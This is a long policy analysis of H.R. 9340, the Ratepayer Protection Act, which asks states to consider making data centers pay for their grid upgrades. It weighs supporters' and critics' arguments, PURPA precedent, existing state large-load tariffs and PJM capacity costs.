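Castor had introduced the SHIELD Act (Stopping Hikes In Electricity from large Load Demands Act) in January 2026 with Mike Levin, a California Democrat. The Ratepayer Protection Act "builds on" that bill, according to tEDmag, an electrical trade magazine. Castor gained the support of the Republicans who controlled the House by working with Evans. Castor called the new bill "an important first step" and urged colleagues to keep going.

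The argument for this kind of compromise is that a modest bill can save households more on average than a strict one if it is much more likely to pass. Suppose, for illustration, that a strict bill would save households ten times as much but has a 5 percent chance of becoming law, while the modest bill has a 90 percent chance. On average, the modest bill would save almost twice as much. This advantage would be smaller if passing the modest bill made a strict one less likely, for example because Congress decided that it had dealt with the problem.

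The House vote suggested that the modest bill had a good chance of passing. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, cited that support on September 30 and called the bill "common sense," according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Supporters could also point out that when Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, tried to pass a binding alternative on September 17, Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, objected.

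On September 30, Husted said that the bill was "the only path that we can take today" and that "No other options remain." The bill fell three votes short of the 60 it needed that day, but it was not the last chance. Thune had mentioned a possible deal on energy permits two weeks earlier, and by December 1 Congress had approved the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which had a stricter rule for data centers.

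Supporters can no longer say that an optional standard was the most Congress would accept, because Congress has passed the stricter requirement. That argument was reasonable in September, when nobody could be sure of a permitting deal. Congress did pass it as part of a much larger bill, though, which gave lawmakers other reasons to vote for the requirement.

### Preventing increases and lowering bills

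Supporters sometimes say that the bill would stop data centers from raising household bills, and sometimes that it would lower those bills. In July, Sen. Jon Husted said it would protect people "from higher electricity bills" (Sen. Jon Husted's office, *Husted leads bill to protect Americans from footing the bill*, 2026). On September 30, he told the Senate that it "will lower electricity prices." Thune made the narrower claim the same day, describing the bill as protection from "increased energy costs."

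The bill's text supports only the narrower claim. In the earlier example, charging the data center its incremental cost prevented a $40 million increase in household bills but did not lower them below what they were before the data center arrived.

Husted may have meant that the bill would prevent an increase, leaving prices lower than they would otherwise have been. But a voter who hears that a bill will lower electricity prices probably expects to pay less than last year. The bill would not cut any existing charge, and because it covers only new requests and contracts, it would not reverse any of the increase since 2024. Even in a state that adopted the standard, electricity bills could rise because of fuel prices or storm repairs.

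Data centers can lower other customers' bills if they pay more than the cost of serving them, and the White House cites several agreements that it expects to do this. In Indiana, the utility NiSource has agreements with Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, that should give the utility's customers back $1.4 billion or more over 15 years. Southern Company is keeping its base rates in Georgia unchanged through 2029, which the White House estimates will save a typical household over $100 a year. However, base rates do not include fuel, and Georgia's average electricity price still rose 17.3 percent in the year to August 2026.

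These savings come from agreements that utilities reached without the bill. To get similar savings under the bill's standard, a commission would have to make data centers pay more than the incremental cost, which the text seems to allow but does not call for. Companies could also lower wholesale prices by building more generation than they need. The Pledge calls for this where possible, but the bill does not.

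## The case that the bill does too little

Most critics of H.R. 9340 accept its principle. Heinrich, the top Democrat on the Senate energy committee, introduced a rival bill in August based on the same principle, arguing that if a company creates the need for expensive new facilities, "that company should pay for it," according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich introduces legislation to ensure large users of electricity pay*. The critics object that H.R. 9340 would not make anyone pay, and that it leaves out many of the costs and harms that people blame on data centers.

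To justify blocking the bill, critics who say it does too little must also argue that it would make something worse or take the place of a better law. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it unanimously, Davidson reported, although the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, had called in June for a national moratorium on new data centers. Representative Jennifer McClellan, a Virginia Democrat, backed the bill as "a good first step" but wanted a law that would require data centers to pay (Portuondo 2026, *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*).

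### A standard that states can decline

When Heinrich blocked the bill on September 17, he called for "real legislation with real teeth" instead of "voluntary pledges or suggestions to states," according to News Radio 690 KTSM's *Democrat Blocks Bill On Data Center Electricity Costs* (2026). Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that wants a moratorium, wrote in August in *The “Ratepayer Protection” Act Won’t Protect Us from Data Centers* (2026) that the bill does not guarantee that any state will adopt its standard.

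Under the bill's text, every state commission could hold a hearing and then decline the standard. The states would still have fully complied with the law, and no data center would owe anything extra.

A state commission without an exemption could not lawfully ignore the bill's requirements, because it would still have to hold a proceeding and explain a refusal. Some critics overstate the bill's weakness on this point. A July article in the Guardian, which the website Note reposted as *Bipartisan bill fails to protect US consumers from datacenters’ true costs*, reported that state commissions "can ignore the law altogether."

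Supporters overstate what the bill would do. In a July 20 statement, the Office of Sen. Jon Husted (2026) correctly explained that states would have to consider the standard, but claimed in the next sentence that the bill "ensures" that large customers, not families, pay for the equipment those customers need. Evans used the same word in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's July statement. Requiring states to consider the standard can't ensure that anyone pays, so Food & Water Watch has some justification for calling the bill the "Ratepayer Deception Act."

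Supporters reply that the bill sends regulators a message to act, as Kevin Freking of the Associated Press reported. Such a message can matter even if it isn't binding, because a commissioner who faces voters or a governor seeking reelection may not want to explain why the state refused a rule that 417 members of the House supported. But a utility that opposed the rule could cite the same law as evidence that Congress considered the problem and chose not to require anything.

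A middle view is that the bill would be a useful signal with a small direct effect. The ClearView analysts' expectation that it would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing fits this view, as does *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, a July commentary from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. In it, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) argued that the Ratepayer Protection Pledge and states' own tariffs had already created a workable framework, and that enforcing it now depended on state legislatures, commissions and governors. The bill is aimed at some of these officials, but its text doesn't show how many of them would change their decisions because of it. Judging that requires looking at how commissions have responded to similar standards in the past.

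### Data centers that have already signed

The standard would not apply to a data center that requested power and signed its contract before the bill became law. If the 1,000-megawatt data center in the earlier example had signed in 2025, households would keep paying the extra $40 million a year.

This gap may be large even though most of the growth is still to come. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that growth from today's level will account for more than 60 percent of the power that data centers use in 2030. But a large data center takes years to plan and build. EPRI based its own 2030 forecast on data centers that were already operating, under construction or announced, and the owners of many of these projects have probably signed contracts.

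States would have two years to decide, and data centers could keep signing contracts in the meantime, which would widen the gap. If the bill became law in January 2027, it would do little for household bills before 2030 in a state with no rules of its own.

Under the bill's text, the standard does not cover older contracts. The amount of money involved depends on how many of the coming data centers have already signed contracts and on what terms.

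The best defense of the cutoff is that companies chose their sites and borrowed money based on the terms they were offered. If states could easily rewrite those terms, lenders might charge more for every later project. The bill also doesn't stop a commission from raising an existing data center's rates in an ordinary rate case, if the contract allows it. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the bill gives households any relief they couldn't get without it.

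### Regional power prices and fuel

Food & Water Watch makes a stronger objection, that the standard covers too few kinds of cost. Data centers would have to pay for new power plants built to serve them, but the bill does not require them to pay for "wholesale market costs stemming from their energy demand."

This reading of the text is also correct. The cost-recovery clause covers upgrades to generation, transmission and distribution. If more demand raises the price of power from a plant that has been running since 1990, there is no upgrade cost to recover. Under the bill, existing customers' capacity costs could still double, as in the earlier example, even if every data center had paid in full for its own lines and substations.

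Fuel prices raise the same problem. Food & Water Watch warns that data centers' demand for natural gas could raise fuel and electricity prices for everyone. A data center that built its own gas plant and never connected to the grid would owe nothing under the standard but would still compete for gas with the plants that serve households.

Supporters can answer that this bill is the wrong place to address wholesale markets, since state commissions do not oversee them. In June, FERC ordered regional grid operators to fix their connection rules for data centers or justify the current ones, according to E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*. But Latitude Media reported that FERC declined to take over the connection process itself. New connection rules also would not directly charge data centers for a higher auction price.

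The bill could also help indirectly. If a data center pays for a new power plant, the region has more supply and prices should rise less. This is most plausible where the utility owns power plants and less plausible in states such as Ohio and New Jersey, where it does not.

The bill leaves out regional prices because of the division of authority, but households still pay those prices. The size of this omission depends on the share of the recent wholesale price increase that data centers caused, which varies by region.

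### Water, pollution and local consent

The bill does not address water supplies, air pollution, noise or land use, and it gives residents no say in whether a data center is built near them. Food & Water Watch says it also fails to address public subsidies for technology companies and the cost of roads.

No one disputes these omissions, and supporters have a fair explanation for most of them. PURPA is an energy law, and the utility commissions that approve electricity rates usually don't issue water permits or make zoning decisions. The bill would not change local governments' existing powers. Davidson reported in July that Democrats on the House committee said they would address pollution and water in other bills.

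The bill's omission of water is harder to defend than its omission of noise, because water can involve the same unfairness the bill is supposed to correct. The principle that whoever causes a cost should pay it applies to water systems as well as to power lines. If a city builds a larger water main and treatment plant for a data center and spreads the cost over everyone's water rates, households pay for equipment they did not need.

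According to *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills* (Edwards, 2026), a bill introduced in early December by Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, would make a data center developer's federal permit depend partly on paying for the electricity, water and other infrastructure its project needs. Nearby residents could comment before the permit decision.

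These omissions are also relevant to Husted's hope that fair rates would win public consent. Klaus and MacCarthy found that public opposition comes more from concerns about resource use, quality of life and AI itself than from electricity costs alone. If they are right, the bill could protect household budgets without removing most of the opposition.

### Whether the bill would encourage more data centers

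Some critics think the bill would be worse than no bill at all. The consumer advocates in the Guardian article said it was "posing as a consumer protection measure" and would raise prices for working people. According to Food & Water Watch, the bill's financial guarantees would reduce how much a utility could lose by building a power plant for a data center that never arrives. The utility would then be more willing to serve data centers, and the public would face more of the costs that the standard does not cover.

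Suppose a utility accepts a second 1,000-megawatt data center because of the guarantees, and the data center pays for all its own upgrades. Those upgrades don't raise household bills, but if the added demand raises the regional price of capacity, households still pay more than if the utility had rejected the project.

The bill would raise household costs overall in this way only if states adopted the standard, if the risk of stranded costs is holding utilities back now, and if the price increase exceeded what households saved on upgrades. Food & Water Watch gives no estimate for any of these. The bill could also have the opposite effect, because a data center that must pay its full incremental cost is more expensive to build. The objection is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that the bill is optional, since a standard that no state adopts would not make utilities more willing to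 build.

Food & Water Watch also says the guarantees mainly benefit utility executives and shareholders. They would benefit, but so would the utility's other customers. When a data center leaves early, the commission can make customers or shareholders pay the remaining cost, or split it between them. Collateral from the data center protects whichever group would otherwise have paid.

The group's June statement, *So-Called AI Data Center "Ratepayer Protection Act" is Egregious Handout* (2026), went further and called the legislation a "fig leaf" for profiteering. Part of that criticism applied to other bills that a House subcommittee was about to consider, which would have made it faster to build and connect data centers. H.R. 9340 has no provisions on permits or faster connections.

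Technology companies' support for the original bill is weak evidence that the bill is a handout to them. It suggests that they did not expect the bill to cost them much, since several had already promised to pay for their own power. But a company that keeps such a promise has good reason to want its competitors to do the same. Google said the bill would help ensure that "all data center operators follow Google's lead," according to Portuondo. Amazon said only that it supported "the idea."

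### Would a weak law take the place of a stronger one?

Food & Water Watch called the bill a "distraction" that gives people the false impression that Congress is dealing with their concerns. Representative Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat who leads the House version of a stricter bill, did not reject H.R. 9340 but said it would be "a mistake for Congress not to do more."

Passing the bill could plausibly delay a stricter law. Congress has little time for any one subject, and members who had voted for the Ratepayer Protection Act could tell voters that they had acted. States would also have two years to decide on the standard, so utilities and data center companies that oppose a stricter law could argue until 2029 that Congress should wait to see what the states do.

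The New Republic's question about vulnerable incumbents reflects a similar concern. Senate Democrats said on September 30 that the bill was little more than political messaging, according to National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026). Husted gave them some support by telling reporters that passing the bill was the only way to "prove to the American people before the midterm elections whose side you're on." Still, lawmakers' motives do not determine whether a law lowers anyone's costs.

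Supporters reply that a first step makes the next one easier. If many commissions declined the standard, Congress could use their published reasons to argue for a binding rule. Some evidence also suggests that weak measures have not reduced the pressure for stronger ones. After technology companies signed the Pledge in March, members of Congress introduced H.R. 9340 and several stricter bills. Heinrich called FERC's June orders a good first step, according to E&E News, but still introduced his own bill in August. The comparison is imperfect because neither the Pledge nor the orders were acts of Congress, and Congress may be slower to return to a subject when it has just passed a law on it.

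Events after the Senate blocked the bill fit the critics' theory better. Within about two months, Congress approved the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, with its stricter rule for data centers. But Thune had raised the possibility of a permitting deal before the second Senate vote, so the larger bill might have passed even if H.R. 9340 had already become law.

The outcome also divided people who had agreed that H.R. 9340 was too weak. A binding rule was progress for those who mainly wanted data centers to pay their costs, but less so for those who wanted fewer data centers, because it came in a bill meant to make energy projects easier to build. Before the House voted, Symons called it a "Build, Baby, Build" vote in *The BAAJA Data Center Trap* (2026). News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) had found in September that critics saw no obvious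 next step after H.R. 9340. This disagreement about aims is probably one reason. Dingell introduced the broader bill at about the time Congress approved the permitting deal, so calls for further measures continued despite the stricter law.

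## Whether a duty to consider changes what states do

Critics of H.R. 9340 expect states to hold a hearing on its standard and then decline to adopt it, while supporters expect the hearing to push states to act. Congress has used must-consider standards since 1978, so both predictions can be compared with how states responded to earlier ones.

### What a commission would have to do

Section 111 of PURPA sets the procedure for considering a standard, and Rose and Meeusen (2006) explained that procedure in a manual for regulators and utilities. The state commission announces a hearing, takes evidence and decides whether the standard would serve PURPA's purposes of saving energy, using utilities' equipment efficiently and charging customers fair rates. The decision must be in writing, based on evidence from the hearing and made public.

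A commission may base the hearing mostly on written testimony, with a short session for cross-examination, and it may examine the standard for all its utilities at once. It can then adopt the standard, change it, adopt part of it or decline it with published reasons.

Any customer of an affected utility can take part in the state's proceeding and see the relevant information that other parties have. Under section 122, a consumer group can recover its reasonable legal and expert fees from the utility only if it substantially helped win approval for its position and the state doesn't already provide for such representation, for example through a public advocate's office.

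A commission that misses the two-year deadline pays no fine, but section 123 lets anyone ask a state court to make it consider the standard. People who took part in a proceeding can also appeal the decision in state court, which reviews it under state law. Federal courts can protect a customer's right to take part, once the customer has tried a state court, but they can't require a particular result. Nothing in PURPA lets a court order a commission to adopt the standard because Congress recommended it.

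### Why Congress can impose the duty

Mississippi argued that even a duty to consider was unconstitutional, because it made state officials spend time on a federal agenda. A federal district court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 1982 in *FERC v. Mississippi*, voting 5 to 4 on this question.

Justice Harry Blackmun's majority opinion started from Congress's power over interstate commerce. Because electricity moves across state lines, Congress could regulate retail rates itself and exclude the states entirely. Blackmun reasoned that Congress could therefore also let states keep regulating on the condition that they consider federal proposals. PURPA left the decision to each state, and a state that objected to the hearings could stop regulating utilities.

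In a partial dissent, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor replied that no state could realistically give up regulating its utilities, and that whoever sets an agency's agenda has real power over it. Ten years later, she wrote the Court's opinion in *New York v. United States*, which held that Congress cannot order states to enact or run a federal program. The opinion distinguished PURPA because that law required states only to consider federal standards. The weak wording of H.R. 9340 has a legal advantage, since the Court has already approved almost the same arrangement.

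### What states did with earlier standards

The 1978 law contained 11 standards for electric utilities, including one that rates should reflect the cost of serving each class of customer. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 Annual Report* (1981) counted 328 electric utilities covered by the law. By June 1980, more than a year before the deadline for rate standards, regulators had adopted the cost-of-service standard for 69 of them, or 21 percent. They had adopted another standard, against unjustified discounts for heavy use, for 83 utilities.

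The commissions' national association surveyed its members again in 1982, after the deadline. According to Rose and Meeusen, 41 of 54 agencies replied, covering 127 utilities. The agencies had adopted the section 111 standards for most of those utilities. They were still considering them for about a quarter, probably because some states had suspended their work during the Mississippi case. Commissions rarely rejected a standard. They put even seasonal rates, the least popular one, into effect for 47 utilities and rejected them for 19.

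These numbers seem to favor the bill's supporters, but the 1978 standards came with help that H.R. 9340 does not offer. In fiscal 1980 the Department of Energy gave regulators and self-regulating utilities $15.9 million, and its staff intervened in proceedings in 11 states. The standards also mostly concerned issues that utilities and their customers were already arguing about, so some commissions would probably have acted anyway. The department credited PURPA with the progress on cost-of-service rates, but it could not compare that progress with what states would have done without the law.

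The department's report is less encouraging about written refusals, which supporters of H.R. 9340 hope consumer advocates could use in later rate cases. For nearly every standard, more than 90 percent of decisions were in writing. But when regulators found a standard appropriate and still declined to adopt it, they published the required reasons in only 38 percent of cases.

Congress added five more standards in 2005, and three have a useful record. Under the time-based rates standard, utilities would offer prices that vary with the time of day. In *Demand Response and Smart Metering Policy Actions Since the Energy Policy Act*, Delurey and Pietsch (2008) found that 38 of 51 jurisdictions (the 50 states and the District of Columbia) had begun to consider it by August 2008. Only 32 had finished, although the deadline had passed a year earlier.

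Most states then declined to adopt it, preferring to review each utility's plans separately, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Smart Grid Legislative and Regulatory Policies and Case Studies* (2011). Some refused because their utilities already offered such rates. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Demand-Response and Smart-Meter Provisions* (2005) had anticipated this, calling the provisions "empty words on paper" if viewed incrementally but a great opportunity if regulators and utilities took the initiative.

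Net metering, which credits customers for the solar power they send to the grid, spread much further, but mostly before federal law required state commissions to consider it. It was available in some form in 40 states by early 2006, according to Cook and Haynes's *Analysis of U.S. Interconnection and Net-Metering Policy*. The deadline for states to decide was August 2008. By 2019, 45 states required utilities to offer it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Net Metering*. The 2006 figure includes voluntary programs, so more than five states may have introduced a requirement in between.

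*Freeing the Grid*, a report on state rules for small generators, gave Congress more credit and called the 2005 law a "catalyst" for improvements. A count of states could miss such improvements, because a commission can raise the size limit on solar systems or the price utilities pay for their power without adding a state to the total. But states had their own reasons to improve their rules. In Colorado, whose new rules Cook and Haynes considered among the country's best, utilities supported a generous size limit largely because of a 2004 state solar requirement.

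The third standard, on connecting small generators to the grid, is the best evidence that a duty to consider can help. Few states had comprehensive rules when FERC began work on its own rules, and by 2011, 47 states had rules of some kind. But the duty was not the only cause. FERC issued rules for small generators in May 2005, three months before Congress acted, and engineers had published a technical standard in 2003. States could copy a detailed text that experts had already debated, and Colorado adopted rules nearly identical to FERC's. H.R. 9340 would give commissions much less to copy, because its standard consists of two short clauses and a definition.

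There appears to be no national count of adoptions for the later standards. According to a FERC summary, a 2007 law asked states to consider requiring utilities to invest in "smart grid" technology, such as digital meters and automated controls. The federal government soon spent almost $4.5 billion on smart-grid projects, so it is hard to attribute what utilities installed afterward to the duty to consider.

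In 2021 Congress added standards on electric vehicle charging and demand response (getting customers to use less power when demand is unusually high). The Tennessee Valley Authority's *Notice of Determinations on the Demand Response and Electric Vehicle Standards* (2024) shows that the procedure is still in use. The authority, a federal power company, asked for public comments and made a determination on each standard for itself and for the local utilities that distribute its power. But one proceeding is little evidence of how many states changed their policies.

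### The tariffs that states already have

By June 30, 2026, 37 states had a total of 104 approved or proposed large-load tariffs and related service rules, according to the Smart Electric Power Alliance's *What is a Large-Load Tariff?*. The alliance, a nonprofit, keeps a database of these tariffs with a North Carolina research center. At the end of March, the total had been 77, according to the NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* (2026). Regulators had approved 51 of the 77, which applied to the customers of 60 utilities.

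Most of the tariff approvals came before H.R. 9340 was introduced. Regulators approved 14 tariffs between 2018 and 2024 and 29 in 2025, Energy Central reported. States also learn from each other without a federal law requiring it. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) examined how other states handle stranded costs when a large customer's project is never built.

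Ohio and Virginia approved two of the best-known tariffs in 2025.

| Term | AEP Ohio | Dominion Energy Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | New data centers above 25 megawatts | Users of 25 megawatts or more with steady demand, mostly data centers |
| Minimum payment | 85 percent of the capacity in the contract | 85 percent for transmission and distribution, 60 percent for generation |
| Contract length | 12 years, including up to 4 years to reach full demand | 14 years |
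| Start | July 2025 | January 2027 |

Under the Ohio tariff, a data center that reserves 100 megawatts and uses only 40 still pays for 85. Its owner also has to show that it can afford these payments, and it owes an exit fee if it cancels the project.

After regulators approved the tariff, AEP Ohio halved its forecast of large new loads, according to Energy Central. Requests fell from about 30 gigawatts before the tariff to about 13 afterward. Developers often ask several utilities for power before choosing a site, and a long minimum payment makes a speculative request expensive. Some of the missing projects may have been real and moved to another state. Either way, a smaller and firmer forecast makes the utility less likely to build equipment nobody uses. The change in the forecast does not show whether household bills fell. Dominion's new class has not started, so its effect on requests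 is unknown.

Both tariffs cover much smaller data centers than H.R. 9340, which applies only at 100 megawatts and above. But they require less than the bill in one respect, because a minimum payment only makes a data center keep paying the utility's normal rates for the capacity it reserved, and those rates may not cover the full incremental cost of new equipment.

Pennsylvania's commission took a different approach in 2026 and advanced a voluntary model tariff for utilities, according to Particle News' *States move to rein in data center costs as Pennsylvania advances tariff*. The model applies at 50 megawatts and above, charges exit fees for canceled projects and makes developers pay more of the cost of connecting to the grid. It also calls for payments into programs that help low-income customers. Utilities would be free not to adopt the model, much as state commissions would be free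 not to adopt what H.R. 9340 asks them to consider.

### How many states would still have to act

If 37 states have a tariff or a proposal, the other 13 have neither. They would probably have to start from the beginning, unless their commission had already held a proceeding that ended without a tariff or their legislature had already voted on the idea.

By contrast, Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri and Oregon already have laws requiring large-load tariffs, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2025). A vote by the legislature is enough to exempt a state, so the bill would probably require nothing more of these four.

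The other 33 or so states fall in between, because the exemptions apply to one utility at a time. A commission that approved a tariff for its largest utility in 2025 would still have to consider the standard for the others, unless it had also examined the question for them. Many utilities could remain, since only 60 had tariffs or proposals in March, while PURPA covered 328 electric utilities in 1980, although mergers and growing sales have changed that number since. But a commission could deal with all its remaining utilities in a single hearing, and many of them may never receive a request for 100 megawatts.

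By a rough estimate, 13 states would face the whole duty, about 33 would face part of it and 4 would face none. The number facing the whole duty may not shrink much before the bill could become law, because most of the recent activity is in states that had already begun. Between March and June 2026, the number of tariffs and rules rose by 27, but the number of states with them rose by only one, from the 36 that Collier, of the Smart Electric Power Alliance, reported for the first quarter.

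The estimate also depends on the meaning of "comparable," which the bill does not define. Tariff designs vary so much that E3 (2026), an energy consultancy, built a common framework for comparing their costs and risks. Energy Central noted that most states have not yet worked out how to divide costs between large users and everyone else. If a court held that a comparable tariff must charge a data center the full incremental cost of the upgrades it requires, far more states would have to hold a new proceeding.

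Small utilities may be exempt from the duty. PURPA covers only those that sell more than 500 million kilowatt-hours a year to retail customers, and Rose and Meeusen explain that the test uses sales from two years earlier. A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, enough to put any utility over the limit. But because of the two-year lag, a rural cooperative could sign a contract with its first data center and build the equipment to serve it before the law applied. If the data center left, the cooperative's other customers would be especially exposed because so few of them would share the cost of that equipment.

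Consumer advocates in exempt states may also be able to reopen the question, even where the state rejected the idea years ago. The exemptions in the amended U.S. House text, dated June 30, lift the deadlines in section 112 and the rule for commissions that miss them. They do not mention another part of section 112, which entitles a participant in a rate case to request consideration of a standard and get a decision. A commission could rely on its earlier findings, so the request might produce only a short answer.

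### How much the bill would add

Nationally, the counts support ClearView's view, reported by Howland, that the bill would "largely reinforce" the spread of large-load tariffs. Regulators in most states had already started work because utilities were receiving enormous requests for power, not because Congress had asked them to.

Net metering is the closest precedent, since about 40 states already had it when Congress told the rest to consider it. About five more states adopted it over the next 13 years. If large-load tariffs followed the same path, a handful of the 13 remaining states might adopt new rules after H.R. 9340, and some of those would have acted anyway. Data centers are spreading much faster than rooftop solar was in 2006, which gives commissions more reason to act quickly but also makes them more likely to act without the bill.

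Counting states could understate the bill's effect if it improved existing tariffs. Many of these tariffs guarantee that a data center will keep paying without ensuring that it pays enough, which is the issue the bill's standard addresses. But the bill's exemptions remove the deadline for many of the utilities whose tariffs could be improved. If the bill exempted only tariffs that charge the full incremental cost, the commissions that regulate these utilities would have a reason to review their tariffs again.

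A mandatory hearing would change the most in states that have done nothing. Some of them probably have few large data centers, and adopting a rule before more are built would cost little and could prevent an expensive mistake. In others, the commission or the utility may prefer to negotiate each contract privately. The bill would at least bring the question into a public proceeding in those states, but the record of the time-based rates standard suggests that many commissions would finish late and then decline to adopt a rule.

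## Which data center costs reach households, and which of them the bill covers

Even if every state adopted the standard in H.R. 9340, households in some regions would still pay more because of data centers. The standard covers the cost of upgrades, meaning new equipment, but some of the largest costs that researchers attribute to data centers come from higher prices paid to existing power plants.

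| How data centers affect a household's bill | Would the standard cover it? |
|---|---|
| Local connection equipment, such as a substation | Yes |
| High-voltage lines that many customers share | In part, because a state can charge only the data centers inside its borders |
| New power plants that the utility owns | Yes, if the commission can link the plant to the data center |
| Stranded cost | Yes when a customer leaves, less clearly when it uses less than planned |
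| Higher fuel costs | No |
| Higher capacity and energy prices in a regional market | No |
| Savings from sharing fixed costs with a new customer | Not mentioned, and a narrow reading would remove them |

### Equipment that a commission can trace

Local connection equipment is the simplest case. If a utility builds a substation that only a data center uses, the commission knows what it cost and who needed it. Utilities already commonly charge large customers for such equipment, so the standard would often change little.

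The cost of shared transmission lines is harder to assign to data centers. The PJM grid region spreads part of the cost of its largest lines across all its states, using formulas that FERC approves. If a data center in Virginia requires a new line, Virginia's commission could charge the data center for the share that Virginia's utilities owe. Households in New Jersey would still pay toward their state's share, because New Jersey's commission has no power over a customer in Virginia.

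PJM's customers paid about $8.0 billion for transmission in the first half of 2026, according to the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the region's independent market monitor. That charge covers the whole network, including lines utilities built long before the data center boom. The standard would apply only to upgrades for new data centers, so at first it would affect only a small part of the total.

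How much data centers owe for new power plants depends largely on how the utility plans. Suppose a utility expects 1,500 megawatts of new demand, 1,000 of it from data centers, and builds one large gas plant for everyone. The data centers might owe two-thirds of the plant's cost, or they might owe the difference between its cost and that of the 500-megawatt plant the utility would otherwise have built. The second amount is probably lower, since small plants tend to cost more per megawatt. The bill's phrase "full, incremental cost" fits the second method better, although a commission could defend either.

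A new data center also makes the utility run its plants for more hours, including expensive ones it would otherwise leave idle. Utilities usually charge all customers the same average fuel cost per kilowatt-hour, so households pay part of the added fuel cost. The standard would not cover this cost because fuel is not an upgrade.

### One data center and a million households

A hypothetical utility has yearly costs of $2.0 billion and a peak demand of 8,000 megawatts. One million households account for half of that peak. The commission splits costs by share of the peak, so each household pays $1,000 a year.

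A 500-megawatt data center then joins and raises the peak to 8,500 megawatts. If everyone shares the cost of the upgrades, each household pays:

Household cost = ($2.0 billion + yearly cost of upgrades) × (4,000 ÷ 8,500) ÷ 1 million

If the upgrades add $60 million a year, the result is about $969, or $31 less than before. If they add $300 million, it is about $1,082, or $82 more. Households break even when the upgrades cost $125 million a year. That is $250,000 per megawatt for the data center, the same rate the utility's existing customers were paying. Under shared rates, a new customer therefore raises household bills only if it costs more per megawatt to serve than the existing customers do.

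The table shows the yearly change for each household under three ways of paying.

| Who pays for the upgrades | Upgrades cost $60 million a year | Upgrades cost $300 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by share of the peak | $31 less | $82 more |
| The data center, which pays nothing else | No change | No change |
| The data center, which also pays its share of the old costs | $59 less | $59 less |

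A commission that adopted the bill's standard would prevent the $82 increase. Households would see no change if the commission read the standard narrowly, requiring the data center to pay only its incremental cost, and would get the $59 saving under the more generous reading.

When upgrades are cheap, the narrow reading leaves households worse off than having no rule. Without a rule, the data center would pay shared rates of about $121 million a year. Under the narrow reading, it would pay only its incremental cost of $60 million, and each household would lose its $31 saving.

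Under the generous reading, if the upgrades cost $300 million, the data center would owe about $418 million a year, roughly three times what it would pay under shared rates. Its developer might build elsewhere, and then households would save nothing.

Now suppose this utility buys its capacity in a regional auction, and data centers across the region raise the price by $100 per megawatt per day. The households' 4,000 megawatts would cost an extra $146 million a year (4,000 × $100 × 365), or $146 per household. A home that draws half as much power at the peak would pay half that increase.

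The $146 is larger than any number in the table, and it's the same however the commission divides the cost of upgrades. Households would pay it even if no data center had connected to their own utility. With the standard in force, each household would still pay $87 more than before under the generous reading.

### What data centers have added to PJM's capacity costs

PJM's price has risen by much more than $100. In the auction for the year beginning in June 2024, it was $28.92 per megawatt per day, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). In the next auction, it was $269.92.

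The main estimates of data centers' role come from Monitoring Analytics, the market monitor, which is funded by fees on the companies that use PJM's markets. The monitor compares what each auction cost with what it would have cost if PJM had left existing and expected data centers out of its demand forecast. The table combines New Jersey's prices with figures from the monitor's *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) and from its presentation, which covers the July 2026 auction.

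| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt per day | Total charges | Attributed to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

Over the four auctions, the monitor attributes $29.4 billion to data centers, or 46 percent of the total.

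The percentage fell even though the data center demand in PJM's forecasts rose from 7,927 megawatts in the first of these auctions to 21,470 in the last. PJM and the governors of its states agreed on a price cap, which FERC approved, and the price reached that cap in the last three auctions. At the cap, more data centers cannot raise the price, and the region runs short of capacity instead. In July, PJM (2026) announced that it had secured 6,831 megawatts less than its reliability standard requires.

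In a simulation in PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), the July price without the cap would have been $554.72, and total charges would have been about $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion. In the invented example, the higher price would cost each household another $335 a year. The cap applies to only one more auction, scheduled for December 2026.

### How much of that reaches a household

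The $6.3 billion from the latest auction includes what data centers will pay for their own capacity, so households will not pay all of it. If every data center in the forecast opens and pays $325 per megawatt per day, data centers will pay roughly $2.5 billion, leaving less than $4 billion for everyone else.

Some utilities are also partly protected. PJM pointed out that the auction price doesn't apply to customers whose supplier owns plants or has already signed a contract with a plant owner. That helps explain why two households in PJM can see very different increases. Egan (2026) noted in *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs* that the amount each class of customer pays depends on utilities and state commissions.

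The effect on the total wholesale price is a better guide to current bills. In the first seven months of 2026, a megawatt-hour cost $116.53 in PJM, and data centers' effect on the capacity market accounted for $10.48 of that, or 9 percent, according to the trade news site Utility Dive (2026). An average home uses about 11 megawatt-hours a year, so its share would be roughly $115 if utilities passed on the cost evenly.

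That estimate leaves out any effect of data centers on what customers pay for energy and transmission. The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that customers were paying more for both. He also said that under PJM's current rules, technology companies could not keep their White House promise to protect consumers, because the capacity market spreads their effect over everyone.

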